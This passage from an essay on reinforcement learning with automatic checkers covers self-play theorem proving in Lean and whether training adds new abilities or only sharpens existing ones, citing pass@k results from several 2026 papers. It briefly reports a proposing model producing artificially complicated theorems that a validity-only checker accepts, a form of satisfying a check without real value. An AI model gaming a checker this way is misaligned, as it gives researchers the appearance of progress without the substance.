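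Proof languages such as Lean offer the strictest checks. In self-play for theorem proving, one model proposes theorems and another tries to prove them. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent the theorems as a network in which related ones are neighbours. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially when new theorems are proposed by a kind of random walk from those already proved.

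That result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, and proving more theorems doesn't necessarily add to mathematical knowledge. Chen and Li point out that in practice the proposing model tends to produce theorems that are artificially complicated rather than fundamental. The proof checker accepts them because it tests only whether a proof is valid. Chen and Li address this by choosing theorems that differ more from one another, as measured by their connections in the network. This helps the model avoid near-repetitions, but a varied set of theorems can still be uninteresting.

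### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker teaches a model new skills or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing skills more reliable, the trained model should do better on a single attempt, but the original should catch up with more attempts.

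*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. The trained model solved 2.1 percentage points more problems than the original with one attempt and about 4.8 points more with 4 to 16 attempts. With 64 attempts, the original model solved more. The paper calls the result decisive, which is too strong for an experiment that cost about three dollars and used a single trained model. But *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes it as common for a model to get better at single attempts while solving a narrower range of problems over many.

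Other 2026 experiments found gains that go further. *KARL* (2026) trained agents from the model GLM 4.5 Air, and after three rounds their best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best score in sixteen. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different training objective on a model with 4 billion weights. The trained model solved three problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, that neither the original model nor one trained with a standard method had solved. The original model assigned very low probabilities to the successful solutions, so it had not narrowly missed them. Three problems are a small sample, though, and the paper leaves further study to later work.

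Whether a solution counts as new depends partly on how many attempts we allow. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts the original model would eventually write any solution. Training that raises a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one half need not add any information about the world, but it brings the solution within reach of someone who can make only 64 attempts.

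Training can't reach such a solution by rewarding it directly, because the model would almost never produce it. It has to reward solutions to easier problems whose methods make the harder solution more probable. This shortens the search in the same way as finding eight 20-bit routines when a program can test them one at a time. The checker helps most when it can detect these intermediate successes, which is much easier for code or a lemma than for an essay.
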